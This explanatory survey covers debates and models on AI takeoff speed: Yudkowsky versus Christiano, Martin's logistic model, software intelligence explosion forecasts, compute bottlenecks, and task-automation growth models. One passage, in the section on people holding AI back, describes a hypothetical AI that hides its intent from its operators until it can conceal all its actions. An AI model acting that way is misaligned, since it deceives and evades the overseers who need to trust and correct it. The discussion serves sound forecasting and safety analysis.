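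Yudkowsky argued that a crowded industry does not guarantee a gradual rise. The Wright brothers' aircraft accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport, and the decisive AI prototype might also come from a neglected corner of a trillion-dollar industry. The strength of Christiano's argument therefore depends on how many groups are working on the missing part itself, which total spending on AI does not measure. Christiano accepted that rapid changes in spending would matter too. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the field went from having spent $100 billion on research in its entire history to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

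### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's other main reply was that feedback can turn a small difference into a huge one. His example was the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction. A pile that almost did so existed before it, but only an hour earlier. A multiplication factor k of 1.001 is barely higher than one of 0.999, but only the higher value keeps a reaction going.

The gap takes many rounds to become large. After 100 rounds, a reaction with k = 1.001 is only about 22% stronger than one with k = 0.999, but after 10,000 rounds it is almost 500 million times stronger. At k = 1.001, doubling takes 693 rounds. A nuclear chain reaction completes these in very little time, but AI improvement would take 29 days to double if each round took an hour, and 58 years if each round took a month. With monthly rounds, k would have to be about 1.06 for improvement to double in a year. Crossing the threshold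 therefore produces a sudden takeoff only if rounds are very short or k quickly rises well above 1.

The pile analogy also partly supports Christiano. While k is below 1, people keep adding new improvements, and each leads to a limited number of others. Progress is twice as fast as people could manage alone when k is 0.5 and ten times as fast when k is 0.9, provided k changes slowly enough for each chain of improvements to finish. If k rose by 0.1 a year, the twofold speed-up would come five years before k reached 1, and the tenfold one a year before. If a single insight took k from 0.2 to 1.5, neither speed-up would come first as a warning. The analogy doesn't settle how fast k rises, which is what the two sides disagree about.

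Christiano argued that AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, which suggested to him a doubling time of around a year. He saw no reason why this should happen only once AI could double its capability in ten seconds. Progress might then double in speed again after six months, and again after three. If the doubling times kept halving from 12 months to 6 to 3 and so on, the whole series would end within 24 months of AI overtaking human researchers, so even Christiano's gradual takeoff could be short.

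He made the same point about the last system before a catastrophe. If it could undergo an intelligence explosion in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and that explosion would have happened first. Both arguments assume that a worse version usually comes first, so that AI passes through all the intermediate speeds. They fail if adding a missing part takes AI from far slower than people to far faster in one step.

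### When people hold AI back

Some thresholds lie outside the AI system. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that wants to act against its operators. It has reason to do nothing suspicious while it can conceal only 95% of what it does, but reason to act once it is certain of concealing everything. Its behaviour might therefore change all at once even if its ability to conceal its actions improved smoothly.

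Regulation can have a similar effect on the economy. Yudkowsky argued that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good when most of the delay comes from approval. He expected world output to stay near its usual trend until some AI was powerful enough to bypass such obstacles. World output could then fail Christiano's test even if AI itself had improved gradually for years, because regulation had kept that improvement from raising output.

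Christiano accepted one such case. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its capability, and then one day became willing. In the three-factor example, permission would be the factor at 1. A rule requiring slow human approval for every experiment would slow research while it lasted, but if AI kept improving by other means, the eventual jump would grow with every year the rule stayed in force. Relaxing the rule gradually would spread the jump out.

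Yudkowsky also asked whether the forecast required every part of research to speed up, including the editors who approve papers for journals. Christiano said he meant the overall output of research, with whatever bottlenecks it had. If a human gatekeeper always set the pace, AI would never double the speed of research as a whole, and his forecast would be wrong. His gradual view therefore assumes that bottlenecks loosen little by little.

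### What either side could predict

Christiano wanted predictions that could come true before a takeoff was over. He expected the value of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to start at less than $10 million a year and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he should not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two years and programmers adopted it everywhere. A smooth rise in Codex's value would therefore support Christiano's view but would be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's.

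Growth in the whole economy would be better evidence. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky expected regulation to make this difficult, but he said that 10% growth clearly due to AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. He could not name an equally clear early sign of his own scenario, because the discovery he had in mind might come only months before the catastrophe. This makes his view harder to test, but it may still be right. Christiano himself saw about a 30% chance that world output would double in one year without an earlier four-year doubling, and a 10–20% chance of something like Yudkowsky's scenario.

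### A model of gradual and sudden onset

Sammy Martin (2020), in *Modelling Continuous Progress*, showed that one equation could represent both positions. He started from Bostrom's model, in which recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, and added a fraction f for how much of a system's intelligence it can use to improve itself. The equation then becomes:

dI/dt = I × (c + s × f × I)

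Here c is the constant effort that people supply, and s is the strength of self-improvement. When f is 0, only people contribute and growth is exponential. When f and s are both 1, the equation becomes Bostrom's equation for a system past the crossover.

Bostrom's version switches f from 0 to 1 at a single level of intelligence. Martin let it follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again:

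f = 1/(1 + e^(−d(I − A)))

A is the level of intelligence at which f reaches one half, and d sets the curve's steepness. With A = 3 and d = 0.5, a system can apply 27% of its intelligence to itself at level 1, 50% at level 3, and 73% at level 5. As d becomes very large, the curve approaches Bostrom's sudden switch. In this model, f represents the lagging factor, and d determines whether it catches up gradually or all at once.

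To compare the two cases with Christiano's test, Martin set s to 5, c to 1, the starting level to 1 and A to 3. He then scaled time so that growth without self-improvement matched that of today's world economy, which doubles about every 23 years.

| Onset of self-improvement | Successive doubling times, in years |
|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 23, 23, 23 |
| Gradual | about 9, 4 and 1 |
| Sudden | about 23, 23 and 1 |

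The gradual case passes Christiano's test because a four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling. In the sudden case, no four-year doubling comes first. The second doubling time given for the sudden case looks too high. Intelligence reaches the threshold of 3 partway between 2 and 4, so by the equation the second doubling should take about 14 years. The sudden case would still fail the test, since growth stays at its old rate until intelligence reaches the threshold.

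The gradual case also reaches every level sooner, because self-improvement starts contributing earlier. Christiano had made this point, writing that a slow takeoff means a larger impact from AI, sooner. Yudkowsky called the phrasing disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to be further in the future. The model does not resolve this dispute, because its threshold is at the same level in both cases, while the two sides may disagree about how far away the threshold is.

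Martin called applying the results to the real economy an "irresponsible assumption" and said these were the second set of parameters he had tried. A gradual onset alone did not produce Christiano's pattern; Martin also had to make self-improvement strong. With s, the strength of self-improvement, at 0.1, takeoff was much slower even when self-improvement began fairly abruptly. Suddenness and speed are therefore separate settings in the model, and they are also separate questions in the debate.

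Martin's model shows that Christiano can consistently accept Bostrom's account of what happens after human-level AI and still expect several years of visible acceleration before it. The model cannot show that Christiano is right, because Martin chose the logistic curve and its steepness instead of estimating them from data. It also cannot show that takeoff will happen, because it assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Under that assumption, growth reaches infinity in finite time whenever self-improvement has any lasting effect.

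Measuring d would require a record of how much each AI system contributed to building the next one. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with invented figures, in which a coding assistant might do 1% of the work of creating a new AI, later systems might do 2%, 5% or 50%, and a system that could do anything people do would do 100%. A rise through many small steps would suggest a low d, while a jump from 5% to 100% in one generation would suggest a high d. But the share of work is a rough stand-in for f, because a system that does half the work may still leave people with the half that takes longest.

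## Whether a fixed supply of computing power caps AI research

The chips that train a leading AI model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If the model could do research as well as a person, its developer would gain a huge research staff almost at once, but no new chips. The staff would need chips for experiments, because researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method works until they train a model with it.

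Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. All progress then has to come from software, which here includes training methods, model designs, training data and the programs that direct a model's work. Progress speeds up only if better software increases the number of AI researchers faster than further improvements become harder to find, and if those researchers can keep making discoveries without more chips.

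### Whether better software outpaces harder problems

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two copies. Suppose doubling the number of copies again takes six papers, and the doubling after that takes 18. Two copies need three months to write six papers, and four copies need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows. If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress then keeps accelerating, and in the model infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

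Software progress is exponential if each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so r is 1 in this case. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. In the long run, r is about 0.6 in the slowing example and 1.7 in the accelerating one. A new capability counts as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

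Progress can slow down and still be fast. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, five doublings take about 300 days and make the software 32 times better. If r is 3, the same five doublings take about 73 days.

Nobody can yet measure r for AI systems that do all their own research, so Eth and Davidson relied on the record of human researchers. They compared how fast software improved in several fields with how fast research effort grew.

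| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (programs that test logical formulas) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The first five estimates come from Epoch AI. Image recognition has the best data, but its range, 0.8 to 2.4, still includes values on both sides of the threshold. The last figure is very rough. It is a typical 28% yearly gain in efficiency divided by the roughly 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

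Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was initially between 1 and 4, because improvements to different parts of the software multiply and new capabilities are often worth more than efficiency gains. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power, which may have produced some of the progress attributed to their work.

### A forecast with the chips held fixed

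Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) breaks the same adjustment into steps.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the first stage of training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
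| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The reasoning behind the fifth step is that much larger computers let researchers look for methods that work only at that scale, and the easiest of these are still undiscovered. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers run out of easy discoveries.

The second step multiplies r by 2, a compromise between 1.7, from small machine learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead is enough to lower the final value to about 1.0, the threshold. Forethought allows for a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

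The forecast starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which means 900 times as much research labour. Forethought assumes that this immediately speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It also assumes, largely by guesswork, that software can become between a million and ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) times more efficient before it reaches its limits.

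Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. It attributes half of recent progress to software and half to chips, so with fixed chips, three years' worth of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress at the recent pace. The forecast barely changes if an AI company has to retrain its models from scratch, because it can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Most of the probability is therefore on a takeoff of months or years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

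The forecast depends heavily on the step that lowers r from 4 to 3. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes a much larger reduction for the same reason. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of AI companies' research spending. If labour and computing power multiply, and companies in competitive markets buy them in the best proportion, labour's weight is one third. Growth in labour alone is then a third as effective as growth in both, so r falls by two thirds. With this reduction, Forethought's 4 would become 1.3 instead of 3, and the later steps would lower it to about 0.5.

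Ho and Whitfill also made new estimates of r. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, though with wide margins of error. Paper counts miss ideas that cross from one field to another. For example, language models use residual connections, a design feature that comes largely from work on image recognition.

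Their other method used OpenAI's inputs. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold a year across the field. These figures give an r of about 0.96 when both inputs grow, and about 0.32 when only labour does. But they leave out research done elsewhere, such as academic work that OpenAI used. If outside effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true r would be higher.

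### The ceiling on the pace of research

Even Ho and Whitfill's reduction assumes that labour and computing power multiply, so that more labour always helps. Other researchers at Epoch AI raised a stronger objection, which Tom Davidson set out in Forethought's earlier note on computing bottlenecks. If labour and computing power are complements, a fixed supply of computing power limits what any amount of labour can achieve. Economists often find that inputs are complements elsewhere in the economy. Epoch AI cited Oberfield and Raval (2014), who estimated that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, is 0.7 in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

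Measure computing power and labour so that both equal 1 today. With computing power fixed, the CES function gives the pace of software progress as:

Y = [α + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is labour, α is the weight of computing power, and today's pace is 1. If ρ is negative, the ceiling is α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, this is 2^2.5, or 5.7 times today's pace. The table also shows the pace with Forethought's 900-fold increase in labour, at the same α.

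| ρ | σ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | no limit |

The ceiling applies to research problems as hard as today's. As the remaining problems get harder, the same effort produces less progress, so research can slow down even while labour is still growing.

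A ρ of −0.25, which caps the speed-up at 16-fold, would also produce Forethought's median initial gain of eightfold. The maximum could therefore be only twice that initial gain, or it could be much higher.

Epoch AI claimed that a σ of 0.7 would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold, but Davidson was not sure where this figure came from. One way to get a similar result is to calculate when progress stops accelerating. In the CES model, progress accelerates only while r times labour's share of the sum in brackets is above 1. Suppose r is 3 when both inputs grow, and labour's share starts at one half. The share falls as labour becomes plentiful, and acceleration ends when it reaches one third. This happens after labour has grown fivefold if σ is 0.7, and after it has grown 32-fold if ρ is −0.2 (σ of about 0.83). With the same starting share, progress never accelerates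 if r is 2 or less.

The ceiling depends on the weight α as much as on ρ. If computing power's weight is two thirds, as its share of spending suggests, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 is only 2.8. But interviews with AI researchers suggest a much smaller weight. According to Forethought, the researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. At ρ = −0.4, that implies a weight of about 0.15 and a ceiling of about 115. The researchers may have underestimated how much they rely on chips. Or spending may be a poor guide to the weight, because Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, which is not competitive. Until the weight is better measured, the ceiling will remain uncertain even if ρ is known precisely.

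### Replies to the ceiling argument

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. He expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0 in AI research, which would put the ceiling at 32 or higher. One reason is that labour and capital replace each other more easily in the long run. The economist Chad Jones suggested that a sudden increase in labour is hard to use at first, but people later invent ways of working that suit the new mix of labour and capital. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks because they would think so fast.

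Fast thinking would speed up only the thinking part of the reorganization. New ways of doing research also need testing, and the tests use the same scarce chips. In the wider economy, people often adapt to a new mix of labour and capital by building different machines, but a company with fixed chips cannot do this. Davidson also mentions the extreme case of AI researchers doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment, which he accepts is impractical. It would not save chips, because the AI researchers also run on chips and would use far more of them than the experiment.

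Davidson's warning against extrapolating so far beyond economists' data is more convincing. AI companies have seen larger changes in the ratio of labour to capital than economists usually study, but their capital has grown faster than their labour. At the growth rates that Ho and Whitfill give for OpenAI, computing power per employee rises almost fourfold in three years. A takeoff with fixed chips would instead increase labour per chip. The lack of data on such a change weakens the case for a low ceiling, but it isn't evidence for a high one.

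He also points out that economists' data show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, even unlimited labour would speed up progress only 5.7 times, so if the survey is right, that version of the formula is wrong. Better researchers may escape the ceiling by choosing more informative experiments and stopping bad ones early, which makes each chip more useful. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the value of better judgement must level off once researchers waste few experiments.

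Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, such as improving every part of the software and designing better experiments. In a survey that Forethought describes, five AI researchers estimated the overall speed-up from 900 times as much labour at between 2 and 20 times, with an average of 5. When they estimated the gain from each source separately, the average rose to 14. Their answers therefore depend strongly on how they are asked, and the lowest estimate is compatible with a severe bottleneck.

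His last reply repeats the earlier point that it is enough for one route to more capable AI to avoid the bottleneck. For example, improving how a model uses tools or splits up a problem takes little computing power. But Forethought itself warns that such improvements may have strongly diminishing returns unless someone trains a better underlying model.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite limited computing power. He defines it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. It has recently grown about tenfold a year, so his threshold is about five years of progress in one. His estimate is roughly in line with Forethought's later figures for three and ten years of progress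 in one, but Davidson worked on both forecasts, so they are not independent.

Some people who expect a very fast takeoff accept that there will be a bottleneck. In a comment on a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, a reader wrote that a shortage of computing power for experiments would obviously slow research, and that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, already assumes this. The post's author replied that what matters is how much it slows research.

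### Whether cheaper experiments remove the ceiling

Davidson also replies that research needs experiments rather than chips themselves. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Software progress would then increase both labour and experiments, so a fixed supply of chips would no longer cap research.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* makes it possible to check this. Apart from a constant, it has software improving at the rate:

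dA/dt = A^φ × F(K, L)^m

Here A is the quality of the software, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour and F is a CES function. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, and m, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at the same time. The returns, r, equal m/(1 − φ). When AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, L grows in proportion to A.

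If K stays fixed and the two factors are complements, F has a ceiling, and growth is explosive only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because software would then improve explosively even with a constant number of human researchers. Davidson supposes that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so that effective K, like labour, grows in proportion to A. Doubling A then doubles both inputs and therefore F, whatever the value of σ. In that case, if φ is below 1, growth is explosive whenever r is above 1, even if labour and experiments are complements.

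The result is very different if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the computing power of the company's largest training run. When training becomes more efficient, the company uses the gain to train a more capable model on the same chips. An experiment at 1% of the new model's scale takes as many chips as before, so the efficiency gains cancel, as Whitfill and Wu point out, and the company can't run any more experiments.

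Learning from smaller experiments would restore growth only if researchers kept getting better at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones. If they can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the largest size, they can do a thousand times as many, but that number still does not rise as software improves.

There is some evidence that researchers can predict the results of large training runs from small ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But OpenAI was predicting how its own method would perform at a larger scale. Researchers choosing between two new methods also have to know whether the one that does better in a small model will still do better in a large one.

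Davidson argues that if algorithmic progress depended on near-frontier experiments, meaning those close in size to the largest training runs, it would already have slowed. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer experiments near that size. Yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that progress doesn't require researchers and near-frontier experiments in strictly fixed proportions worldwide. It is weaker evidence about the leading companies, which hold a growing share of the world's chips and may be able to run as many such experiments as before.

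The same point explains why Forethought lowered r so little when it removed growth in computing power. If the number of experiments that matter did not grow in the past, historical estimates of r already reflect their scarcity, and a fixed supply of chips changes little. If smaller experiments also drove progress, their rapid growth in number contributed to past progress, and r should fall by more. But better software reduces the computing power that smaller experiments need, so they are also the ones most likely to remove the limit on research.

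### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself instead of borrowing an estimate from manufacturing. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for years between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ from how much more computing power per employee the companies used as it became cheaper relative to wages.

One version of the calculation uses raw computing power as the input to research. The other uses the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models, found by dividing its research compute by its training compute.

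| | Raw computing power | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Standard error that allows for errors in the data | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Implied relationship | strong substitutes | strong complements |

σ cannot be negative in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 means that research needs computing power and researchers in fixed proportions. With the first estimate, an intelligence explosion is possible if r is above 1. With the second, adding AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more frontier experiments.

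The estimates differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power and a shrinking share on wages. Measured by the falling price per calculation, this shift looks like substitution, with companies using more computing power in place of researchers' work as it got cheaper. But if the relevant price is that of a frontier experiment, the shift looks like dependence, because companies had to pay for ever larger experiments that researchers' work couldn't replace.

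At least one of the two versions must be badly wrong, because their estimates lie on opposite sides of σ = 1, each more than two standard errors away even with the larger errors. The standard errors do not show which version is right. The second estimate also does not firmly establish fixed proportions, because the manufacturing figure of 0.7 is within two standard errors of it.

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to guess at several inputs. Their roughest guess was for research compute. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

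The assumption also weakens a test that might have favoured the second version. If raw computing power were the right input, as in the first version, adding training compute to the calculation should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. It could have changed greatly even if the first version were correct, because Whitfill and Wu calculated research compute from training compute. The same data therefore appear on both sides of the equation, and once training compute is included, the estimate depends only on how the number of employees varied with prices.

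*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed they used a third as much. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research and training. An error in Whitfill and Wu's ratio would not affect σ if the ratio was off by the same factor every year, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about how companies use their chips.

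### How large experiments have to be

More recent work has not resolved the disagreement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists only one estimate of σ between labour and experiments. That estimate comes from Whitfill and Wu, who are among the paper's authors, and the paper calls their findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, acknowledges that computing power for experiments could strongly complement research labour but leaves it out of its model.

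The September paper cites evidence that the benefit of better algorithms depends on model size. By one estimate, they reduced the computing power needed for the first stage of training 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold a year in frontier models. If these rates lasted five years, the gain would be about eightfold in small models and almost a hundredfold in frontier models. Some methods must therefore help large models much more than small ones, and a company that ran only small experiments might reject them. Researchers could still discover such methods using little computing power if the advantage followed a regular trend as models grew, because they could then detect the trend in a series of small models.

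Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle the matter. A company could randomly give its researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how much each group improves the software. This would measure how much a shortage of chips slows research without relying on prices or guesses about company budgets. Researchers could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in larger ones. But testing them at the frontier would require enough chips for a frontier training run, which very few organizations have.

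## Whether tasks still done by people hold back the rest

Most of the models in the previous section assume that AI already does all of the research. Until AI can do all research tasks, part of every project will move at human speed. A company with plenty of chips and a million AI programmers might still have to wait while a few employees decide which results to believe.

### The last tenth of the work

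Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 90% of the work 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other ten don't change, so the project now takes 10.9 days. By Amdahl's law, the project is about 9 times faster. If AI does 99% of the work at that speed, the project takes just under two days, which is about 50 times faster.

| Share of the work that AI does | Gain if AI is 100 times faster | Gain if AI is instant |
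|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | no limit |

If AI does 90 days of a company's 100-day project in less than a day, people still need ten days for the rest. Even instant AI would then save less than a day, whereas the project would take about six days if the existing AI took over five of the ten remaining days of work. Once AI does most of the work, how many more tasks it can learn therefore matters more than how fast it does the others. If people still had to do a single task that took one of the original 100 days, the project would speed up less than 100-fold.

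### Tasks as complements

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each task. Economists have a more flexible version for whole economies, the task-based growth model. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), used it to treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began more than 200 years ago. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a simplified form of the model. With the productivity terms folded into capital K and labour L, it reads:

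Y = [β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, β is the share of tasks that machines do, and ρ is below 0 because the tasks are complements. Raising β has two opposite effects. The same capital is spread over more tasks, so each gets less, while the same people have fewer tasks to do and can spend more time on each.

If machines become so productive that their tasks cost practically nothing, the first term disappears. Output is then L × (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0, automating 90% of the tasks multiplies output by ten, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, it multiplies output by about 27, and automating 99% multiplies it by about 720. The gains are larger at σ = 0.3 because abundant machine work can partly make up for scarce human work. A research team could have machines run a thousand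 tests instead of thinking hard about which ten to run. But output stays finite as long as people do any of the tasks.

The remaining tasks also come to dominate costs, because buyers spend less and less on whatever becomes abundant. For example, Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of American business income rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, although chips improved enormously over that time. This is what one would expect if computing and the economy's other work are complements.

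Aghion and colleagues concluded that bottlenecks might hold growth back, but that growth could still explode if AI took over every task in both production and research. In their model, the share of automated tasks follows a path they set in advance. A takeoff forecast also has to explain how fast that share rises.

### Davidson's moving bottleneck

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, the one with three CES functions mentioned in the section on combining factors, made the share of automated tasks depend on AI progress. AI systems can do more tasks as developers train them with more computing power and better algorithms, and the tasks they take over include research on chips and software. Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of economically valuable work to when it could do all of it. His central estimate was about three years, a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's sense.

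Bottlenecks and acceleration coexist in such a model because the set of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking. Suppose, for illustration, that raising AI's share of research from 20% to 100% would take ten years at the human pace, spread evenly over the 80 percentage points, and that AI does its share instantly. By Amdahl's law, research goes 1.25 times as fast when AI does 20% of it, twice as fast at 50% and ten times as fast at 90%. The whole transition then takes four years, with three spent going from 20% to 60% and one going from 60% to 100%.

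The tasks people still do limit the speed of research throughout those four years, yet research keeps speeding up. Harder final tasks would not change this result much. If each of the last ten percentage points took ten times as much research as each earlier one, together they would take 12.5 years at the human pace, but only about seven and a half months at the speed research had reached by then. The example does not apply if more research cannot automate the last tasks, for instance because the law requires a person to do them. If 5% of the work stays with people for good, research never goes more than 20 times as fast as before.

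Later work has studied different parts of this question. *GATE* (2025) combines advances in computing power, algorithms and automation in a model of the whole economy, which users can run with their own assumptions. Forethought's 2025 forecasts, which Davidson worked on, start where his older model ends, with AI that already does all the research. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past.

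### Measuring past automation

Official statistics do not record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. For each sector they studied, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, then estimated how much of each task machines were doing, decade by decade. Across American private business, the average share done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In computer manufacturing, the figure was 4.2%.

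To calculate growth from these shares, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks automated next are, on average, those in which labour is least productive and which therefore use the most labour. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as inverting a large matrix, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks that are easy for people, such as walking or recognizing a face, tend to be hard for machines. Automating a task that occupies many people frees more of them for other work, so under this assumption automation accounts for more of past growth.

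Output per worker in private business, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. By the formula above, concentrating people on fewer tasks contributed at least 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. That leaves at most about −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and for every other source of growth. Nearly all the measured growth in productivity must then come from better machines. Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

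They also estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of the later growth in productivity would not have happened. The tasks still done by people would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and for the software industry it becomes negative. ChatGPT's estimate of how much of a task machines did in 1957 could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimates of the lead have also changed between versions. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk in February, gave it as about 5% a year.

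### Free software and free thinking

Jones and Tonetti first work out what happens if some tasks become free overnight and nothing else changes. If those tasks make up a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Cognitive work accounts for a third of costs, and making all of it free would raise output by about 18%.

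Jones later published a similar figure in a journal essay. He put the gain at 19% even if AI replaces half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2.

"Nothing else changes" is a strong assumption, because it leaves everyone who used to do cognitive work idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the labour in those jobs would double and, with σ at 0.3, output would rise by about 48%. Retraining that many people would take years, so the lower figure, which assumes nobody changes jobs, may be a reasonable guide to the short run. The change could be much quicker in an AI company, since a researcher who no longer writes code can start designing experiments the next day.

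### Growth when the tasks keep moving

In the full model, automation leads to more automation. Machines do more tasks, output rises, part of the output pays for research, and research improves the machines. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and assume that 20% of output is invested, that people improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year, and that new ideas get harder to find as old ones accumulate. They run two scenarios that differ mainly in how fast machines improve. The table gives the figures from the 29 March 2026 version, which they label preliminary.

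| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve as fast as computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6% a year | 9.5% a year |
| Initial growth in income per person | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome if machines eventually do every task | growth explodes, but not within 75 years | infinite income before 2060 |
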